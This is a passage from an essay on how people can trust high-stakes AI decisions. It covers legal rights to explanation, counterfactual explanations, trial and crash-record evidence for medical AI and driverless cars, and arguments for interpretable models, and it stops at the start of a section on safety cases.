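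According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the same court ruled that day that general economic statistics used in a score are not the customer's personal data. The court did not decide whether an explanation of the scoring logic would have to mention those statistics. PPC Land also reports that a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind one person's score of 85.96 percent.

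### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right depends on a decision being automated, or on someone relying heavily on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they consider that the effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, so a refused borrower would ask the lender, not the firm that built its model.

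Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, emergency triage, and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI in medical devices and vehicles generally counts as high-risk under a different provision, so a patient whose scan a model misread, or a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, would usually have no claim under Article 86. The article also does not apply where other EU law provides the same right.

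It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Amendments entered into force in July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on Annex III high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, in a section on remedies, so its date may not have changed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a lender that received a request today could argue that the rules for such systems don't apply yet. I don't expect borrowers to be able to rely on Article 86 with confidence before December 2027.

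### What would have changed the decision

The CJEU suggested that CK might learn how different data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. A counterfactual explanation shows a person which change in their data would have led to a different decision. It doesn't describe how the model works, so a company can provide one without publishing the model, and people can understand it without technical training.

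Suppose a lender computes a score by halving an applicant's income and subtracting their debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $10,000 scores 15, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000, or that she would have got it with a debt of $5,000.

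To choose between such answers, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that is enough. If *x* stands for the applicant's data, *x′* for the altered data, *f* for the model and *y* for the output she wants, a computer searches for the *x′* that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises altered data that do not produce the wanted output, and the second, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the original. Raising the weight λ forces the search to find data that produce the wanted output.

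The lender's advice then depends on how it measures distance. In dollars, cutting the debt by 5,000 is a smaller change than raising income by 10,000. But incomes usually vary more than debts of this kind, so a lender might divide each change by the typical spread among applicants. If that spread is 20,000 dollars for income and 5,000 for debt, the income change counts as 0.5 and the debt change as 1, and the lender would advise her to earn more instead. Both answers describe the model correctly, but she might be able to act on only one.

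Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that telling people what would change a decision gives power to whoever selects the explanation. The person can follow the advice or ignore it, but hasn't learned enough to question it. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to move house or accept mental health treatment without knowing why the system links either to the child's safety. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to comply. Pamuk accepts that such an explanation, if correct, helps people get what they want, but would rather have officials publicly justify the whole system by standards that citizens have decided on through politics.

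A counterfactual can also be accurate and useful but leave out the fact that would have given the applicant grounds to complain. Suppose the lender's formula in the loan example also subtracted points for the default rate at her old school, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest's model did. It would still be true that a higher income would have secured the loan, but telling her so would not reveal that her school had counted against her.

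### Real reasons that people can use

Giving people reasons protects them only if the reasons are the real ones. CK had grounds for suspicion because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her an equally inaccurate account that fit the refusal, she would probably have noticed nothing. A company can mislead people this way unintentionally if it relies on a post hoc method that produces inaccurate explanations of its model. An applicant can check the facts in a letter against her own records, but she has no similar way to check whether those facts decided the matter.

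An applicant refused credit must also be able to act on the reasons she is given. Raising her income might require a new job, which could lower her score if the model gives weight to long employment. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. If she believes the refusal was a mistake, she needs someone with the authority to reverse it. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for that in many automated decisions, but the US notice explaining a refusal doesn't by itself oblige the lender to reconsider. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation of why the state denied someone benefits can't overturn the denial without an appeals process.

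She describes what happened when Indiana tried automating decisions about who was eligible for welfare. People received denial notices giving "failure to cooperate" as the reason, and they had nobody to call about it. In the past, a state senator recalled, they could have asked their caseworker which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign.

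## The view that proven results are enough

Reasons for a decision are most useful to someone who wants to dispute it or plan for the next one. A woman who has just had a mammogram can do neither, and mostly needs the reading to be right. On the view that proven results are enough, her best protection is evidence that women do better when the clinic uses an AI model to read mammograms than when it doesn't. If that evidence is good, the clinic may use the model even though nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs.

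### Treatments that nobody could explain

The main argument comes from the history of medicine. The systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* repeats an example from the AI debate, that doctors regularly gave aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued more generally in 2019 that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine," a remark quoted in *“Just” accuracy?*, which rejects his conclusion. London thinks empirically supported accuracy matters most in a medical AI system. On this view, demanding explanations would hold software to a standard that much good medicine could not meet.

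Relying on a convincing explanation can also lead to bad decisions. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict death. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining AI offer false comfort of a similar kind. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the output, but not what the model detected there. A doctor who sees the lung highlighted may assume the model recognised pneumonia, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. The three researchers think rigorous validation protects patients better than these explanations do. *Explainability and Trust in Deep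 Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, also lists instability and limited fidelity among the faults of these methods.

Durán and Jongsma draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. On this account, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output because developers have validated the model, it still works well when its inputs change slightly, and it has a good record in use. Durán and Jongsma don't think this settles what the doctor should do, because a correct prediction doesn't determine which treatment is right for the patient.

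Reliabilists have difficulty saying which cases the process has to be reliable for. A model may be right about 95 percent of pneumonia patients and wrong about nearly all those who also have asthma. A doctor treating an asthmatic patient needs to know the model's accuracy for patients with asthma, but will look for it only if someone has thought to check them as a separate group.

Some clinicians would be content with proven results. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on diagnosing rare diseases, reports that one clinician thought a good randomised trial would be enough to establish trust, as it would for a new heart drug. Many other interviewees wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

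### A randomised trial of breast screening

The pneumonia project tested its models on old records. A randomised trial instead uses the model in practice and measures what happens to patients, so it can reveal harm caused by following the model's advice. It may still miss harm to a small group if most other patients benefit.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, is a good example of such evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

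In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The detection rates in the first row below are from the same paper, and the other figures are from Gommers and colleagues.

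| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some cancers would never have made the woman ill. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The researchers aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly rules out a 20 percent increase but does not establish whether AI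 support reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, but the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity looks more decisive than it is. Sensitivity here is the share of all the cancers, those found at screening plus the interval cancers, that screening caught:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detection alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74 to about 78 percent. Most of the gain in sensitivity would therefore have appeared even if none of the additional cancers had needed treatment. The European panel thinks many did need it, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

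This is strong evidence for a clinic that wants to do what the Swedish clinics did, and it required no account of how the software computes its score. The evidence doesn't support letting the software read mammograms alone, because a radiologist looked at every examination and could check the marks on the image.

### Waymo's crash record

People who want to judge driverless cars by results can use data from a great many miles of driving, though they have no randomised trial. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that the public should judge these cars on such data and not on one viral video.

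*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares these cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

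Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo weights its human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

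An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, avoids the adjustment. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

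Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 across the whole urban area. But Teoh and colleagues also leave out Waymo's most minor crashes, and they still find that Waymo has about 76 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, compared with Waymo's figure of 90 percent. Since both methods find a large reduction, the choice of benchmark is unlikely to account for it. There is much less evidence on some kinds of crash. Only three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, so Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

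Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious crashes of several driverless fleets and found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash causes injury. They can't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often, and Waymo points out that crashes that set off an airbag, which doesn't depend on anyone being inside, also fell by 82 percent.

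Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car safe, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes. A good record on city streets didn't show how the software would handle a closed ramp.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much harder to count than injuries because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

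(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A death-free record is convincing if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be unlikely to achieve it. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

If *p* is 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the RAND study. Americans suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so an injury-free record would need to cover only about 4 million miles.

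A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of having none. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND researchers did not mention two aerospace analyses from almost 25 years earlier.

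Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. But human drivers in the same areas were involved in only about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than the RAND figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

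Waymo has driven over five times as far since it began, but it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths alone. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so outsiders could already learn something from a separate count of deaths.

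### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for all *n* miles, but a software update can change *p*. Strictly, the count of miles must then restart from zero. Waymo added about 215 million miles between February 2025 and June 2026, or nearly 13 million a month. At that pace, a single version would have to stay unchanged for almost two years to reach 275 million.

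Waymo pools the miles from all its versions instead. It argues that splitting them by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's effect so far, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove the last 10 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo relies on tests before release and a documented safety case.

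Medical software changes too. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

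If a system is updated after its trial, a clinic needs either new tests or a reason to believe that the update did no harm. Engineers can give such a reason only if they know something about how the system works, so understanding it has some use even for people who care only about results.

### The evidence regulators get

Few medical AI products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*. To get clearance, a manufacturer usually shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no trial in patients.

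In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, and found none for about 43 percent. Some manufacturers of those devices may have given the regulator unpublished test results. But the researchers also accepted tests on past cases as validation, so many of the remaining devices had no evidence of how their use affects patients. A hospital that accepts a device without explanations because it expects proven results may therefore lack those results too.

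US road regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles those cars drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police at Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not say whether that rate was high or low. The president of IIHS says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

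### Where the comparison with drugs weakens

Confidence in a drug rests on more than trial results. Even when nobody knows exactly how a drug works, researchers can use biology to judge which differences between patients might matter, such as pregnancy or weak kidneys, and a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. A model's inputs vary with the scanner, how staff keep records and the care patients already receive. A model's success in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that it will work in the next than a drug's success would be.

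London's supporters can reply that developers should test the model in more places. The European panel also cites non-randomised studies of AI-supported screening in which detection rose by 17 and 18 percent. Repeated success under varied conditions can make up for some of the missing theory, although models that tested well have failed in new settings.

Regulators also keep watching drugs after approval, because trials are too small to catch rare harms. By the same 3 / *p* rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. Regulators could watch AI as closely without contradicting London's argument. They would need to know how often people use each system and how often it fails, and to record which version was running.

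A harder problem is that some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants its model rejects.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that greater accuracy might offset a model's opacity when doctors decide whether further treatment is futile. That accuracy would be hard to measure, because such predictions can be self-fulfilling, like those in the radiotherapy example.

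## The view that high-stakes models should be readable by design

A lender can't tell from results alone whether its model refuses the right people, but if the model is simple enough, the lender can also check it by reading it. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, hospitals, courts and lenders should stop relying on opaque models with explanations attached and use readable ones from the start.

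Her argument is about post hoc explanations that imitate an opaque model. If the imitation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant can't tell whether they are in that group.

This holds only for explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual explanation describes only a change that would have led to a different decision, so it can be exactly true, though Rudin objects that a lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for the applicant.

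Rudin also has practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

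### A points score worked by hand

Doctors have long used scores in which each fact about a patient adds or subtracts a whole number of points, and the total corresponds to a risk. The invented loan score below has the same form as one Rudin gives for predicting re-arrest.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debt payments take more than 40% of income | +1 |
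| Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| Same employer for at least five years | −1 |

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 3))

Suppose an applicant missed a payment in March, spends 45 percent of her income on debt, has a ten-year credit history and has worked for the same employer for six years. Her score is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, and her risk is 1 / (1 + e), or 26.9 percent. A lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 20 percent will refuse her.

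She can now see what to do. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, her correct score is 0 and her risk is 4.7 percent. If it wasn't, bringing her debt payments below 40 percent of income would lower the score to 1 and the risk to 11.9 percent, which is also enough. A loan officer can see that the score leaves out savings, and so can consider them without counting them twice.

A computer can learn the points from past cases. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind Rudin's example, looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

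prediction error + λ × (number of facts used)

The weight λ is the penalty for each extra fact. A similar formula for rule lists measures error as the share of past cases the model gets wrong. Setting λ to 0.01 in that formula means that the list gains a rule only if the rule lowers this share by at least one percentage point.

The search is hard because a computer can't adjust whole numbers gradually. If each of ten facts can be assigned any of 21 whole numbers, there are about 17 trillion combinations. RiskSLIM rules out most of them without trying them, and can finish the search within minutes when the number of facts is moderate.

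Some developers also keep models short so that people can use them under pressure. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of rules for treating injured children, allows fewer than ten logical steps so that doctors can work through them in real time.

### Curves that a reviewer can edit

The loan score treats an applicant who spends 41 percent of her income on debt like one who spends 90 percent. An additive model avoids this by giving each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, set out the general form. With *p* as the probability of default and terms for pairs of inputs, it is

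log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default, and β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each *f*ᵢ is the curve for one input, such as debt. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers two inputs together, since heavy debt, for example, may raise the risk more for someone with a short credit history. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, too many to read, so developers usually keep only a few. One method fits the single-input curves first and then adds whichever pairs most reduce the remaining error.

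A reviewer reads the model by plotting each curve. If the debt curve has a height of 0.7 where debt is 45 percent of income, that level of debt multiplies the applicant's odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, compared with a height of zero. The reviewer looks for curves that slope the wrong way and for jumps with no obvious cause. A jump at a cut-off the lender used to apply, for example, may reflect its old policy rather than the applicants' risk.

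The reviewer can then redraw the curve. Because the model only adds its terms, flattening one curve removes exactly what that curve contributed to the predictions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) cites GAM Changer, an interactive tool for such edits.

Removing an input and refitting the model is riskier than correcting that input's curve. A hospital that removed asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained the model might find that another input, such as an inhaler prescription, had picked up the same misleading pattern. Leaving asthma in lets its curve absorb the pattern, and the hospital can then correct the curve. The reviewer would still have to check the pair terms that involve asthma.

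Related inputs also make the curves harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues fitted additive models to artificial data whose outcome depended directly on three inputs. When they replaced one of these with a closely related input, the average error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. Someone who saw only the second model would have had little reason to doubt that it used the right inputs.

### Why a simple model often exists

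Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept. A finite dataset can't single out one model. With 1,000 past loans, for example, a lender can measure an accuracy of 80 percent only to within about 2.5 percentage points, and many different models may fall in that range.

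Rudin argues that when a large and diverse set of models can predict with similar accuracy, the set probably includes a simple one. As evidence, she points out that very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data. Her argument shows that a readable model is likely to exist for many problems, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular hospital's data or provide a way to find it.

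A large Rashomon set also means that the choice of model can decide who gets a loan. Two lenders could use equally accurate, fully readable models and disagree about the same applicant. Rudin considers having this choice an advantage, since experts can pick the model whose basis they find most sensible. For instance, a lender could drop an input that is hard to defend if another model is just as accurate without it. But the lender then has to justify its choice on grounds other than accuracy.

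### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful facts, such as income or blood pressure. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on the contest data.

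A broader comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), supported her view. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off".

Newer results are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark of 51 datasets with a leaderboard that researchers keep up to date. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking of 99 entries as it stood at the end of October 2026. The best readable entry came 58th. It was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees.

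| Method | Readable? | Rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost | No | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |

The ratings work like chess ratings. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets, even if only narrowly. By these ratings, the EBM should beat CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on about 30 percent of datasets, and it should beat Kumo-Tabular on about 2 percent.

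The last column is a better guide to how much accuracy a user gives up. It shows the average reduction in error across all 51 datasets if the best method for each replaced the EBM. If an EBM scored 0.80 on the measure used in the pneumonia study, where 1 is perfect, a 21 percent smaller error would raise the score to about 0.84. The column overstates the advantage of any one rival, since no single method is best on every dataset.

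Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a class of opaque models that largely postdates Rudin's argument. Developers typically train such a model on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The model then makes predictions for a new table from the labelled examples in it, without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how these models compute their answers.

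Their lead does not extend to every kind of data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a model called TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on a large set of intensive care records, while XGBoost, an older method similar to CatBoost, scored 0.819. How much performance is lost by choosing a simple model also varies widely. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several methods on seven datasets, again with 1 as a perfect score. Logistic regression came close to XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but fell far behind on another (0.476 against 0.942). A decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so much of the loss came from choosing the wrong readable model.

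*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help much in predicting which would perform best, so developers need to try several.

Defenders of readable models can fairly object that benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed data. Erickson and colleagues tested every method this way and acknowledge that reworking the inputs could change the ranking. Rudin's experience suggests that reworking the data matters. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team made much larger gains by reading its models to find faults in the data and then correcting those faults.

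TabArena also draws its training and test cases at random from the same records. On such a benchmark, a reviewer who corrected the asthma rule would lower the model's score. A hospital may therefore not want some of the accuracy that readable models give up, although the leaderboard doesn't measure how much.

It is harder to show that simple models do better once conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, compared models that predict deaths in intensive care, using records from 2008 to 2019. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 to 0.760 on later patients, while a logistic regression with measurements chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because its performance was more stable. But the neural network predicted deaths among the later patients slightly better, which would matter more to a hospital.

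*Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable models in medicine, considers a difficult hypothetical choice between two models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and detects 75 percent of imminent arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully follow and detects 85 percent, so it would catch 100 more of every 1,000 arrests. The article argues that such gaps often exist because developers have invested too little in readable models. That is a good reason to fund better ones, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two today. If a trial showed that the opaque model saved more lives without many more false alarms, the hospital would need a strong reason to refuse it.

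Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. The ban would not apply to the cardiac arrest model, and it would apply less often as opaque models become more accurate than readable ones on more tasks. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well readable methods do on the same task. That rule would remain useful, because buyers would learn how much more accurate the opaque model is. Rudin doubts that vendors will offer simple models unprompted, since few customers would keep paying for three rules they could copy.

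Developers may also be able to use foundation models to improve readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses them to choose which pairs of features to include as terms in an additive model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

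### Images, language and driving

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each one. Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of an image with examples from its training data. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which two patches it matched but not what made them similar.

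Concept-based models make predictions through intermediate features that people can name. Koh and colleagues introduced a well-known version, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. Given a knee X-ray, one part of the model estimates features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and another part grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. A radiologist who notices that the model has missed a bone spur can correct the estimate and get a new grade.

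The estimates can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, the model might report a probability of 0.84 for a bone spur in images from a specialist clinic, where arthritis tends to be severe, and 0.81 for similar images from elsewhere. A radiologist would read both as "probably a bone spur", but the part of the model that grades the arthritis could use the difference to identify the clinic. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept-based models leak information and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it. Developers can restrict the estimates to yes or no, which leaves less room for hidden information, but then the named features have to capture nearly everything that matters, or the model becomes less accurate.

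When a system has to handle language, developers can use one model to read the text and another to make the decision. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) propose that a language model should handle the conversation while a separate model that people can inspect does the quantitative reasoning. All three are affiliated with a company that has built such a system. A lender could similarly have a language model extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, then use a points score to assess them. The extraction would still be opaque, but a clerk could check each figure against the documents.

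The same division is less helpful in driving. Engineers can write a readable rule that a car must not enter a closed lane, but the car can follow it only if its software recognises the closure. Waymo's software repeatedly failed to do this. Nobody can check what the software has recognised while the car is moving at freeway speed.

### What a reader can certify

Someone who reads the loan score can certify that it uses only four facts, that a missed payment always adds two points, and that the applicant's sex never enters the sum directly. These statements hold for every possible applicant, whereas a test covers only the cases it includes. The reader can also recalculate any past decision to check whether the lender followed its own rule.

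*No silver bullet* shows that the reasons people read off even short, simple models can include conditions that make no difference. For example, someone working down the Broward County rules for a 30-year-old man with five prior offences would note that he is not 18 to 20, that he is not 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and that he has more than three offences. Only the number of offences matters, because anyone with more than three gets the same prediction at any age. A computer can quickly find the shortest sufficient reason for models of this kind.

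Reading the score doesn't show whether its basis is fair or lawful. The point for staying with one employer looks harmless, but it may disadvantage people who left work to care for children. To find out, someone has to compare scores across groups of applicants. Earnest's alleged use of school default rates could have appeared as a line in a readable model, but a reviewer would have needed to know lending law and have data on applicants' race to recognise the problem.

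A reader can't tell from the score whether the records behind it are correct. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement error, and that nobody should treat them as causal without checking them against expert knowledge. The reader would also need repayment records to confirm that 26.9 percent of applicants with a score of 2 will default.

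## The view that assurance needs a documented case open to challenge

A lender's repayment records can confirm the risks that its points-based credit score predicts, but they can't show whether the score will work for a new kind of customer. Safety engineers expect every kind of evidence to have gaps like this, so they want developers to write out why a system is fit for a stated use, attach evidence to each step, and give the argument to independent experts who look for flaws in it.

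The resulting document is an assurance case, or a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Engineers wrote such cases long before machine learning. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring operators in British waters to show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards, and not just to follow a list of rules.

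A case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. Each piece of evidence then needs an argument for why it supports its claim, because accurate evidence can still lead to a wrong conclusion, as the pneumonia records did. Engineers use "defeater" for a doubt that, if true, would overturn a claim even though its supporting evidence is correct.

### A case for a tool that flags urgent chest X-rays

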